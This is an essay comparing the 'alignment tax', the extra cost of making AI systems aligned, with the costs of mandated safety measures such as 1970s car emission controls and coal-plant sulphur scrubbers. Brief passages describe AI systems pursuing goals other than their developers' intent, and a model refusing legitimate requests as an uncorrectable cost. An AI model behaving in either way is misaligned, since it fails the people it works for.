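# How large mandated safety costs have been, compared with the cost of making AI safer

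## What an alignment tax is and how to compare it with a mandated cost

The alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned AI system over an equally capable one built without regard to alignment. An AI system is aligned when it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend, rather than pursuing some other goal that its training happened to produce. Aligning a system takes researchers, computing time and months of testing, and can leave it worse at some tasks. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum where researchers discuss the subject, warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because the cost may take forms like these as well as money.

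The size of the tax matters because an AI company that pays for alignment while its rivals do not may lose customers to them. A government could remove that disadvantage by making every company pay. For decades, governments have required car makers to fit catalytic converters, power companies to scrub sulphur from coal smoke, reactor builders to install safety systems, and drug companies to run trials before selling a medicine. The cost of those rules gives some idea of how much safety a society will force an industry to buy. Comparing that cost with an alignment tax takes some care, since a car regulator counts dollars per vehicle and an AI researcher may count extra computation.

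### Where the idea comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, estimated the alignment tax as extra development time, though he did not use the word "tax". His estimate appears in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* dates to February 2017. He imagined two projects building an advanced AI with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One takes every shortcut, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success. He claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore need at least three years if the other project needed two, and at least twelve if the other needed ten.

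Much of the support for his argument came from other kinds of engineering. He wrote that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. NASA wrote almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. He thought the real safety premium on hospital equipment was probably above 50%, even excluding what he called the bureaucratic premium. He also thought that, even without regulation, a nuclear plant that usually doesn't melt down is harder to build than a coal plant. He offered these as impressions and cited no cost data for them.

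Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, considered how the same cost affects competition between developers. He observed in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much one has to give up. He wanted alignment methods that impose minimal overhead, and would count a method as a success only if the fraction of resources it consumes falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. He reasoned that no developer can adopt a costly method alone, because by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation might prevent that, though Christiano expected enforcement to be hard within one country and harder between countries. He also thought that society would accept some loss of efficiency for reliable alignment, and that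 each increase in the loss would make coordination more difficult.

Christiano was lecturing on the alignment tax by 2020, and the LessWrong entry credits him with distinguishing two responses to it. Companies and governments can find the will to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it. A mandate is a way to get the tax paid.

### Leike's three kinds

Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, split the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay in circulation by January 2023. The *development tax* is the money, labour and compute that a developer uses to align a system before release. For InstructGPT, the version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike's "pretty rough" guess was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. The *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay that alignment work adds before release. It was about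 nine months for GPT-3, and Leike thought three months would be enough once the tools existed. The *performance tax* is the capability lost through alignment, or the extra compute needed to recover it.

That last clause makes it possible to put a price on a drop in test scores. Suppose an aligned model scores lower on a task than the unaligned version. A developer can often raise the aligned model's score by using more *inference compute*, the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it. One simple way is "best-of-n", which means running the model n times on the same task and keeping the best answer. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match the unaligned model's score, Leike calls this a T% alignment tax.

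Leike gives two examples. If the aligned model must always run twice, it uses 200% of the original compute, and the tax is 100%. In the second example, the model runs four times on 10% of tasks, and he multiplies four by 10% to get a tax of 40%. This is a mistake, as a reader of the essay pointed out, because it counts all four runs as extra when the unaligned model would have needed one of them anyway. The other 90% of tasks use the same compute as before, so the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original compute, and the tax is 30%. In general, running a model n times on a fraction f of tasks gives a tax of f × (n − 1).

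The formula implies, as Gooen explains in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026), that a developer could spend 100 times the normal amount on the one action in a thousand that might do catastrophic harm, and the system's total cost would rise by only about 10%. This works if someone can tell in advance which actions are dangerous.

The compute measure has limits because extra compute cannot make up for some losses. If a model refuses a legitimate request, for example, running it four times may produce four refusals. The tax can also be negative. Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which considers training AI systems to follow the law, calls that outcome an "alignment subsidy".

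### How large is large?

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax "might be prohibitive" in a competitive market, since a company 10% more expensive than its competitors could lose a lot of customers in the long run. Customers whose software calls a model through an API (a connection between programs) can switch especially easily. He said companies cannot afford significant alignment taxes if nobody enforces universal standards. His one market example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he conceded that the products also differed in other ways.

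This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and later data on the market for language models only partly support it. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied purchases through OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models. Their most credible estimate, based on day-to-day price changes among companies hosting the same model, is a price elasticity just above one. A host that raised its price by 10% would soon lose slightly more than 10% of its usage, which would hurt the host but not ruin it. They call the estimate preliminary, and it covers the short run, whereas Leike was talking about the long run. The same study found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence but still drew under 30% of the usage. *State of AI* (2026), also based on OpenRouter data, reports an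 even weaker link between price and use across models, with a 10% lower price associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. That figure is a correlation between different products, and better models tend to cost more, so it can't be used to predict what happens when one seller raises its price.

Buyers also put up with large differences in running cost at the top of the market. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad index of ability. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) puts the cost of running the whole index at $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,753 with Opus, 54% more. However, Kimi K3 was much slower, and Taboga argues that switching costs, bundled products and customers' trust also protect established companies. An alignment tax is harder to defend than such a price gap if customers get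 nothing they value in return. Leike's 10% therefore looks about right as the point where a tax starts to lose a company significant business, but too low as the point where it drives the company out of the market.

An alignment tax counts as *substantial* here if it adds at least 10% to the cost of the system. From about that size upwards, we can no longer count on companies to pay it voluntarily, and a mandate might be necessary. A second threshold is 100%, which doubles the cost, as with Leike's model that must run everything twice. Both thresholds are well within the range that researchers take seriously. Vivek Hebbar, sketching possible situations for a debate, considered the tax a real problem from 1% to 100 times the compute, and no concern below 0.001%. Yudkowsky's 50% falls between the two thresholds, though it measures time rather than cost.

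### Overhead and price share

A safety cost can be expressed as a percentage in two ways, which differ considerably when the cost is large. *Overhead* is the added cost divided by the cost of the same product without the safety measure. *Price share* is the added cost divided by the price of the product with the safety measure. If a machine sells for $1,000, of which $200 pays for a guard, the guard's price share is 20%. Without the guard the machine would cost $800, so the overhead is 200/800, or 25%.

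If s is the price share, the rest of the product accounts for 1 − s of the price, and so

overhead = s / (1 − s).

Conversely, an overhead of o equals a price share of o / (1 + o). A 10% overhead is a 9.1% share, and a 100% overhead, which doubles the cost, is a 50% share. The two measures are nearly equal for small costs, but the difference grows as the share rises. A safety measure that accounts for three quarters of the price has an overhead of 300%.

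An alignment tax is an overhead, measured against the system without alignment. Cotton-Barratt, in *Safety tax functions* (2024), likewise describes a 10% safety tax as spending on safety equal to 10% of the spending on capabilities. Studies of regulated products may give the cost as a share of the retail price, which has to be converted to an overhead before the two can be compared.

Leike's T% is an overhead on inference compute alone, but the price a customer pays also covers training the model, salaries and profit. If running the model accounts for half the price, a 10% compute tax raises the price by 5%, provided the company passes on exactly the added cost.

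### What the rule caused

Suppose a law requires a $300 part in every new car, and two thirds of new cars already had it. The law added $300 to the remaining third, an average of $100 per car. That $100 is the *attributable cost*, the share of a safety cost that firms would not have paid without the rule. The other $200 is voluntary. A study that counts the part in every car will overstate what the government forced the industry to pay. A study can also understate it if manufacturers fit the part early because they expect the law, since that spending then looks voluntary.

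An alignment tax and a mandated cost can differ greatly, as Yudkowsky's rocket shows. Perhaps most of the rocket's cost goes into preventing an explosion, but nobody would buy the rocket otherwise, so its builders would spend nearly all of that money without a law. Some alignment work is similar. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. In one comparison, human evaluators preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to pay for that work. The comparison did not account for content restrictions, which customers may dislike, and a mandate would have to force companies to do that kind of alignment.

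### One-off costs, running costs and delay

A developer pays once to design a safety measure and again each time it builds or runs the measure. As sales grow, the design cost per unit falls, but the running cost per unit does not. Alignment research that costs $100 million adds $100 per sale across a million sales and $1 per sale across a hundred million. A model that must answer every question twice costs twice as much to run, however many customers it has. According to Leike, most of InstructGPT's development cost did not depend on the model's size, so the same work on a model ten times larger would have added a much smaller percentage to its cost.

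Leike shows that a large percentage tax can add a much smaller percentage to a model's total development cost if it applies to only a small part of that cost. In his hypothetical example, AI systems do the alignment research for each new model, using compute worth 1% of the model's development cost. If the researchers insist on AI systems with such heavy safeguards that they carry a 1,000% tax, the cost of the research rises from 1% to 11% of the development cost.

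It is uncertain whether alignment will remain a one-off cost. Cotton-Barratt contrasts problems that can be solved once, such as protecting buildings with fire-resistant materials, with problems like computer security, where each advance opens new lines of attack and the spending never stops. He expects the required safety spending for a dangerous technology to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level, and he thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether the world can coordinate to pay. Leike's more recent essay *Alignment is not solved* has evidence for both possibilities. Simple additions to training almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, but he expects many current methods to falter once people can no longer understand what the models are doing.

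The *output penalty* is the share of a product's useful output or performance that a safety measure uses up. It is fairly easy to convert into money. If a device takes a fifth of a power plant's electricity, the owner needs five plants to deliver what four did before, an overhead of 25%. As long as costs rise in proportion to capacity, the formula is the same as for price share, with the penalty in place of s. Leike makes the same kind of conversion when he expresses lost performance as the extra compute needed to recover it.

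The cost of delay is harder to estimate, because it depends on what else happens in the meantime. A company that releases a product late loses sales, which one can estimate, but it may also lose a race. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, imagines a world in which the first AI system past some threshold improves so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage. In that world, a project that takes 100 days longer loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. If AI takes over the economy gradually over decades, the 100 days hardly matter, and price and performance decide the outcome. A mandate that delays every company it binds equally doesn't put any of them behind the others, but they still lose sales and may fall behind a rival in a country without the rule.

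## Catalytic converters and the 1970s emission standards

In the 1970s, American carmakers had to clean up their cars' exhausts. The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act limited emissions of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel), carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. A car without controls emitted 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, and the law would allow 0.41 grams from the 1975 model year, a cut of 95%. Carbon monoxide was to fall by 96% in the same model year, and nitrogen oxides by 88% in the next. A car had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles.

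Existing controls could not meet the limits, and Congress knew it. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) explains that Congress chose such strict limits on purpose, to make the industry develop new devices. The rule was a *technology-forcing standard*, a legal limit beyond what existing technology can meet. Congress based the limits on health and did not weigh them against cost.

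### How a converter works

The three pollutants are hard to reduce together. An engine that burns its fuel more completely emits less carbon monoxide and fewer hydrocarbons, but it also runs hotter, and heat makes the nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. Before 1975, carmakers dealt with this by changing how the engine burned fuel. They gave it more air and less petrol, delayed the spark, compressed the mixture less, and fed some exhaust gas back into the cylinders to lower the combustion temperature. *Automobile Emission Control* (Walker, 1975), written for the Economic Council of Canada, reported that these changes made cars worse to drive.

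A catalytic converter is a chamber in the exhaust system that cleans the gases leaving the engine. It contains platinum and palladium, spread over pellets or a ceramic honeycomb. These metals speed up the reaction of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide with oxygen, producing water and carbon dioxide. Walker puts the reduction in emissions at about 90% for hydrocarbons and 83% for carbon monoxide when the car also has the usual other controls. Lead ruins the catalyst, so these cars needed unleaded petrol, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required all but the smaller petrol stations to stock it.

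The oxidation converter does not remove nitrogen oxides. A three-way converter removes all three pollutants, but only if the engine keeps the ratio of air to fuel almost exactly right, which requires an exhaust sensor and electronic fuel control. About 85% of 1975 cars had catalysts, mostly oxidation converters, and most manufacturers switched to three-way converters when stricter limits arrived between 1979 and 1981.

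### What the forecasters expected

Congress asked EPA to have the National Academy of Sciences study whether the industry could meet the limits. The Academy's committee reported in 1973, and its best-known cost figure is $138.20, from the report's chapter *Manufacturing, Costs, and Producibility*. This is the price to the buyer, in 1972 dollars, of the hardware that carmakers would add in the 1975 model year alone. It excludes fuel and upkeep. The converter and its catalyst pellets account for $57.60, and most of the rest pays for better exhaust recirculation, a new carburettor and electronic ignition. In *The California Emission Experiment*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote that the controls would add "a highly profitable $138.20" to the price of a 1975 car. The committee had allowed the manufacturer a profit of 10% of the list price.

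Carmakers had been adding emission controls since 1966, so the total cost of controls on each car was higher. By the same estimates, it would be $258.80 for a 1975 car and $392.80 for a 1976 car, which would need more catalysts for nitrogen oxides.

In 1973 Chrysler took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* to warn that a car could cost as much as $1,300 more "to own and drive" after 1975. This is more than nine times $138.20, but it was also based on a figure from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy had estimated that the 1976 system would cost an average of $260 a year compared with a 1970 car, counting fuel, maintenance and a fifth of the increase in the purchase price. Chrysler multiplied $260 by five years. The increase in the purchase price made up only $370 of the $1,300, and fuel and maintenance made up the other $930 or so.

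Chrysler had also picked the most expensive way of meeting the limits, the "dual catalyst" system, which used one catalyst for nitrogen oxides and another for the other two pollutants. The committee thought several other systems would cost under $100 a year, and it told Congress it was "greatly concerned" that the industry was moving toward the dual catalyst, the worst of the systems.

Prices more than quadrupled between 1972 and 2002, and converting everything to 2002 dollars makes the numbers easier to compare.

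| Estimate | Car | What it covers | 2002 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy, $138.20 | 1975 | Hardware new that year | about $600 |
| Academy, $392.80 | 1976 | All hardware added since 1966 | about $1,700 |
| Chrysler, $1,300 | 1976 | Hardware since 1970, plus fuel and upkeep for five years | about $5,600 |
| Later studies | 1981 | All emission-control hardware | $875–1,350 |

### What the equipment cost

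The 1975 forecast was never properly tested, because EPA relaxed the limits before they took effect. Chen and colleagues report one estimate that the sticker price rose by $207 to $352, in 2002 dollars, over the equivalent 1974 car. That is well under the Academy's $600, which was for a car that met the original, stricter limits.

The 1981 model year is a better comparison. By then the limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide had reached their original levels, and the cost of the equipment peaked. The studies that Chen and colleagues collected estimated that the equipment cost roughly $875 to $1,350 per car, excluding fuel and maintenance. The Academy's estimate of $1,700 for a 1976 car covers the same kind of cost and was between 25% and 95% too high. Some of the gap must be because the 1981 limit on nitrogen oxides was less strict than the one the Academy had assumed.

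If we take $9,000 as a round figure for the average new car in 1981, or about $18,000 in 2002 dollars, the emission controls made up 4.9% to 7.5% of the price. That is an overhead of 5.1% to 8.1% on the price of the car without them, below the 10% that counts as substantial for an alignment tax. With the upper estimate, the overhead reaches 10% only on a car that sold for less than about $7,400 at the time. Some cars did sell for less, and their buyers probably paid a higher percentage, because the controls weren't proportionally cheaper on small cars. A study of 1990 models found that they cost an average of $504 on compact cars and $586 on large ones.

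The same car also carried seat belts and other safety equipment, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates cost $569 in 2019 dollars, or about $400 in 2002 dollars. Together, the emission controls and safety equipment cost $1,275 to $1,750, which is 7.1% to 9.7% of the car's price and an overhead of 7.6% to 10.8%. The combined overhead therefore came close to a substantial tax, but exceeded 10% only if the highest estimate of the emission cost is right.

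The cost attributable to the standards was probably lower. Fuel injection and electronic controls reduce pollution, but they also make a car run better, and manufacturers might have adopted them anyway, so it is unclear how much of their cost to attribute to the standards. The study of 1990 models assigned a quarter of the cost of fuel injection to emission control and estimated an average of $862 per car. Counting only parts used solely for emission control gave $627. Both figures, in 2002 dollars, are below the range for 1981, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that costs fell slightly while the limits stayed the same.

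Car prices did not rise by the full cost of the controls, at least not immediately. In some years when the controls became more expensive, average car prices fell. Chen and colleagues cite a model in which manufacturers absorb the entire cost in the first year and pass on about two thirds of it in the next. Carmakers could also recover money less visibly, by turning standard equipment into paid options or by using cheaper carpet and tyres. Their profits fell sharply in both periods of new standards and then recovered, but both periods also had recessions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the standards had only a minor effect on total sales.

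### Fuel economy, power and drivability

In the early 1970s, emission controls increased fuel use as well as hardware costs. Walker estimates that the controls used before the catalytic converter reduced the mileage of an average North American car by about 20%, which means the car needed about 25% more fuel to travel the same distance.

A car that got 15 miles per gallon before the controls and travelled 10,000 miles a year would need 167 more gallons a year with them, which would cost $67 at the 40 cents per gallon that the Academy assumed. The Academy estimated that all the emission hardware carmakers had added up to 1973 cost $100 per car, so the extra fuel would cost more than the hardware within eighteen months.

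The cars were also less pleasant to drive. According to Walker, they hesitated and stumbled when accelerating, were difficult to start, and lost a substantial amount of power. On some of them, a pump that blew air into the exhaust used up to five horsepower. The industry described these as problems with "drivability". The Academy's committee recognised that they caused drivers real frustration and delay, but found this harm especially difficult to express in dollars.

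*The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards* (Bresnahan and Yao, 1985) uses a statistical method to price the performance that cars lost because of the standards of 1972 to 1981. For the first standards of the 1970s, the lost performance cost more than the equipment, and more than the wasted fuel. Counting only the equipment would therefore miss more than half of what those standards cost.

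The penalty then shrank, even though the limits became stricter. Because the converter cleaned the exhaust outside the engine, engineers could tune the engine for driving again. Walker found that fuel economy and drivability improved substantially on cars that had one. The Academy had predicted that 1975 cars with catalysts would use significantly more fuel than 1973 cars. But two later studies estimated that installing the converter saved the owner a net $65 or $310, including fuel and maintenance. The Academy's estimates were for stricter limits than the 1975 cars had to meet, which may explain some of the difference.

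For the next round of standards, the Academy expected cars with the dual-catalyst system to use about 25% more fuel than a 1970 car, and cars with a three-way converter and fuel injection to use 10–15% more. Bresnahan and Yao found that by 1981 better technology had allowed manufacturers to improve their cars, so the latest standards cost much less than people had believed. Horsepower data support this finding. Large cars lost a good deal of power in the first years of regulation, while small cars lost little. Between 1979 and 1981, engines became smaller in every class but kept roughly the same power.

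It's hard to say how much of this recovery was due to emission technology. Carmakers had other reasons to build more efficient engines, because petrol had become expensive and Congress had passed fuel-economy standards in 1975. According to Access Magazine, those standards required an increase from about 15 miles per gallon to 18 by 1978 and 27.5 by 1985. But the first improvement, in 1975, came before they took effect, and Walker's account of how the converter made it possible is convincing.

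Lost drivability is the nearest equivalent in this case to Leike's performance tax. The loss was largest under the early, looser limits, which the industry met by making engines run badly. An early measurement of a performance tax can therefore be a poor predictor of the later tax if engineers find a way to add the safety measure without interfering with the rest of the product.

### Delays and waivers

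The industry never had to meet the original limits on the original dates. The 1970 law allowed EPA to postpone them by a year if manufacturers had tried in good faith to meet them and failed, and the manufacturers applied for a postponement. Their case that the limits were not feasible was weak. The Academy's committee had found that four types of engine could pass the 1975 tests if one catalyst change was allowed during the 50,000 miles, and that the industry could build enough of them. The manufacturers replied that the controls would fail in customers' hands and that assembly problems would stop production. Nader did not believe they had tried in good faith. There were doubts about Chrysler in particular, which was spending only 10–16% as much on emissions research as General Motors or Ford.

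Manufacturers also suggested installing catalysts only in California at first. Universal Oil Products, a catalyst supplier, told EPA that each converter would then cost three or four times as much because it would make only a tenth as many. Nader calculated that this would raise the price of a $50 converter to $150–200. The cost per car depended heavily on whether the rule applied nationwide.

EPA did grant a delay, and set weaker interim limits for 1975. Congress postponed the original limits again in 1977.

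| Grams per mile | No controls | Original limit | Actual limit in 1975 | When the original limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 in 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 90 | 3.4 in 1975 | 15 | 1981, with waivers |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.4 | 0.4 in 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 |

Even the 1981 limits had exceptions. EPA let about a third of the petrol cars of 1981 and 1982 emit up to 7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, twice the limit. Small American manufacturers, such as American Motors, could also get a waiver from the nitrogen oxide limit, which Congress had already loosened to 1 gram per mile. A manufacturer faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car it sold that broke the limits and wasn't covered by an exception.

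Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) notes that regulations often include such "escape hatches" in case compliance costs far more than expected. The $875 to $1,350 on a 1981 car is the cost of the rule after Congress and EPA had softened it, so it may understate how much a government can force an industry to pay. If the government had insisted on the 1975 deadline, the cost might have been much larger. Carmakers would most likely have used the dual catalyst, with its 25% fuel penalty, to meet the original 1976 limits, and the delay gave them time to develop a better system.

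Even after the delay, the interim limits for 1975 were 83% below the emissions of an uncontrolled car for both hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. These limits were strict enough that most manufacturers installed catalysts. The industry made most of the required cut on time and got five or six more years to make the rest, which Chrysler had said would bring buyers very little.

### How far to trust an early estimate

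For many rules, the only cost figure available is a forecast, so the accuracy of past forecasts matters. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared government forecasts with later studies for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules. They counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within 25% of it or within the forecast's stated range. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for six.

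Some of those rules cost less than expected because they achieved less than expected, so their low costs may not be a reason to discount every forecast. If companies ignored a rule and so spent little on it, Harrington and colleagues count the forecast as too high. The emission standards of the 1970s raise a similar problem, since a forecast for the original limits will look too high next to the cost of weaker ones. Harrington and colleagues also compared costs per unit of pollution, and found that EPA and the workplace-safety regulator had guessed too high about as often as too low. The exception was rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, where forecasters consistently overestimated the unit cost. A cost per car is closer to this per-unit measure than to a rule's total cost.

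Carmakers' forecasts have been less reliable than the government's. For the 1981 standards, EPA expected an increase of $388 over a 1979 car (in 2002 dollars), while General Motors expected $529 and Ford $596. *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992), by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that manufacturers' estimates were usually higher than the agencies'. Chen and colleagues cite an EPA comparison in which the agency's forecasts for vehicle emission controls were within about 20% of actual costs, while the manufacturers' ranged from 50% too low to 140% too high. However, EPA was assessing its own forecasts, and Chen and colleagues conclude that regulators' forecasts of emission costs were typically somewhat too low.

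*Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs* (Anderson and Sherwood, 2002) examined vehicle and fuel rules that followed the 1990 changes to the Clean Air Act. All the forecasts tended to exceed the actual change in price, though EPA's were the closest. The oil industry's forecasts for cleaner petrol were sometimes two to four times the actual increase. For cars, this is weaker evidence of overestimated costs than it seems, because carmakers may not pass on the full cost to buyers. If they pass on only two thirds, a perfectly accurate cost forecast will look 50% too high when compared with prices.

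Regulators can also greatly underestimate costs. The National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) found that EPA had underestimated the cost of emission rules for 2004 to 2010 trucks by a factor of two to five. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, prices rose by more than $21,000 when EPA had expected $5,000. NADA was opposing new fuel-economy rules at the time, and it took its evidence from surcharges on manufacturers' invoices, which may include more than the cost of the equipment. But only a very large markup would explain a fourfold difference.

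Harrington and colleagues give new technology as one of the main reasons that forecasts are too high. This is a particular problem with technology-forcing standards, because the forecaster has to price equipment that is still being developed. The Academy's committee considered a three-way converter with fuel injection and thought it would cost less to run, but based its main estimate for 1976 on the dual catalyst because most manufacturers were planning to build it. An agency's forecast of the cost per car is worth using as a central estimate, with a wide margin on both sides. A manufacturer's forecast is better treated as a likely upper bound, especially if it was published in a full-page advertisement.

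## Sulphur scrubbers and carbon capture at coal power plants

The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act covered power plants as well as cars. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the eyes, nose and throat and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes this gas from a plant's exhaust, and by the end of the 1970s US rules effectively required one on every new coal plant. In 2024, EPA issued a rule requiring some coal plants to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide as well, but repealed it in September 2026, before any plant had to install the equipment. Both systems use part of a plant's electricity, much as a safety check uses part of an AI system's compute. A scrubber uses very little, while carbon capture uses about a fifth or more.

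### How a scrubber works

In the most common type of scrubber, the exhaust gas passes through a mixture of powdered limestone and water. The sulphur dioxide reacts with the limestone and with oxygen to form gypsum, the mineral in plasterboard:

SO₂ + CaCO₃ + ½O₂ + 2H₂O → CaSO₄·2H₂O + CO₂

*Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2004) reports that these scrubbers historically removed about 90% of the sulphur dioxide, and that the best later ones removed 98–99%. The plant uses each load of limestone once, then sells or dumps the resulting gypsum. The scrubber needs electricity to pump the slurry and push the gas through, but the reaction needs no heat from the boiler.

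*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) traces sulphur scrubbers to a London power station in 1926. But American power companies had no reason to buy them, because cleaner exhaust brings in no extra revenue. Only three commercial scrubbers were running at American power plants in 1971.

### The rules of the 1970s

In 1971, the EPA limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in the coal, about 75% below the average at the time. The law required the EPA to base the limit on the best technology that had been "adequately demonstrated". A company could comply by installing a scrubber or burning low-sulphur coal.

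Power companies went to court, arguing that scrubbers had not been adequately demonstrated. The argument had some merit, because early scrubbers corroded badly and clogged with solids. Operators sometimes had to shut a unit down after a few days and clear it with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. Taylor and colleagues heard of one company that needed about forty people on a shift to service a single module.

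EPA worried that its limit would not survive repeated lawsuits, so it spent heavily to prove that scrubbers worked and were affordable. Federal research spending on sulphur control peaked in 1975. By then, EPA had paid for three 10-megawatt prototypes at the Shawnee power plant, and engineers used what they learned there to develop the scrubbers that plants worldwide use today.

Congress then stopped new plants from meeting the rules just by burning cleaner coal. Its 1977 amendments and the EPA's 1979 standard required them to remove 70–90% of their sulphur dioxide, even if their coal contained little sulphur. Popp (2001) explains in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* that this was meant to protect mining jobs in states with high-sulphur coal. Some of companies' spending on scrubbers therefore went towards protecting jobs rather than making the air cleaner.

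Companies could still avoid the cost by not building new plants. The 1979 standard did not apply to old plants unless the owner substantially modified them, and Taylor and colleagues found that this gave companies a reason to keep old plants running. In the early 2000s, only about 30% of US coal capacity had scrubbers. Germany, by contrast, required scrubbers on all its large existing coal plants in the early 1980s. Scrubbers cost more to install on existing plants than on new ones.

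In 1990, Congress replaced the percentage requirement with a national cap on emissions and tradable permits, which let companies choose the cheapest way to cut emissions. Popp cites an estimate that scrubbers produced 45% of the reduction in 1995, while switching fuels, for example to low-sulphur coal, produced the other 55%. This suggests that the scrubber mandate had been an expensive way to reduce sulphur at many plants.

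### What scrubbers cost

In 1976, a scrubber for a 500-megawatt plant burning high-sulphur coal cost $127 million in 1997 dollars, or $254 per kilowatt of capacity, according to *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis* (Rubin, Taylor and colleagues, 2004). The cost of a scrubber that did the same job fell by half over about twenty years.

*Use of experience curves to estimate the future cost of power plants* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2007) models a coal plant with modern pollution controls but no carbon capture, at a cost of $1,229 per kilowatt in 2002 dollars. A scrubber at half the 1976 cost would make up about 10% of that total, an overhead of about 12%. At the full 1976 cost, it would make up about 19%, an overhead of 23%. The comparison is rough because the scrubber costs are in older dollars, which makes them look too low, and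 assume a coal with more sulphur, which makes them look too high.

The overhead on electricity is probably similar. In the same model, the scrubber and the controls for dust and nitrogen oxides together add about 20% to the cost of electricity from a plant without carbon capture. Judging by the equipment costs above, the scrubber accounts for about two thirds of this, or about 12%. The first scrubbers cost twice as much to build and more to run, so their overhead was probably over 20%.

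Safety therefore added more than 10%, and possibly 20%, to the cost of a new coal plant in the late 1970s. An alignment tax of 10% counts as substantial. But most electricity came from plants without scrubbers. Coal supplied just over half of US electricity in the early 2000s. If 30% of that coal power came from plants with scrubbers, the average overhead across the whole electricity supply was about 2%.

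Scrubbers became cheaper as companies built more of them. Each time the world's scrubber capacity doubled, the cost of building one fell by about 11%. Taylor and colleagues examined 88 American plants with at least twelve years of experience and found that the cost of operating, maintaining and supervising scrubbers also fell, by 17% with each doubling of the total electricity that plants with scrubbers had generated. Part of the improvement came from better staffing. In the late 1970s, the people who ran the boiler usually ran the scrubber as well, but by the 1980s many plants had chemical engineers or specially trained operators.

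However, the cost of scrubbers rose before it fell. Rubin and colleagues explain that early designs performed poorly and that fixing them made scrubbers more expensive than engineers had expected. Long-run averages like the 11% often leave out this initial increase.

Popp agrees with Taylor and colleagues that the mandate made scrubbers cheaper, but they disagree about how well it encouraged invention. Popp found that scrubber patents granted before 1990 reduced operating costs but did not help plants remove more sulphur, as he expected, because companies gained nothing by exceeding the standard. Patents from the 1990s, when companies could sell permits they didn't need, reduced operating costs and helped plants remove more sulphur. Taylor and colleagues reply that the best scrubbers already removed 95% of sulphur by 1989, and that most of the fall in capital cost had happened by then. Both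 may be right, since Popp measured how patents affected operating plants, while Taylor and colleagues looked at the best new designs.

### How carbon capture works

Carbon dioxide is harder to remove than sulphur dioxide because coal plants produce far more of it. Suppose a plant burns 100 kilograms of coal that is 2.5% sulphur (the US average in the early 1970s) and two thirds carbon. It produces 5 kilograms of sulphur dioxide and about 240 kilograms of carbon dioxide, almost fifty times as much.

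The usual way to capture carbon dioxide at a coal plant is with a chemical solvent, normally amines (compounds related to ammonia) dissolved in water. The exhaust gas rises through a tall column while the solvent runs down, and the amines bind to the carbon dioxide. The solvent then goes to a second column, where heat breaks the bond and releases nearly pure carbon dioxide. The solvent then returns to the first column, while the plant compresses the carbon dioxide (to about 136 times atmospheric pressure in Rubin and colleagues' model) so that it can be piped away and stored underground.

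Most of the energy goes into regenerating the solvent in the second column. The amines must bind carbon dioxide strongly enough to pull it out of a gas that is mostly nitrogen, and breaking that bond takes a lot of heat. The plant must also heat the water in the solvent and boil some of it, because the steam helps carry the carbon dioxide out. This heat usually comes from steam that would otherwise drive the turbine.

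A limestone scrubber avoids all this by using its limestone only once. Some scrubbers regenerate their chemicals, but they make up only about 2% of the world's scrubber capacity. A plant cannot use amines only once, since it would have to replace huge quantities of expensive solvent every day.

### Output penalty and electricity cost

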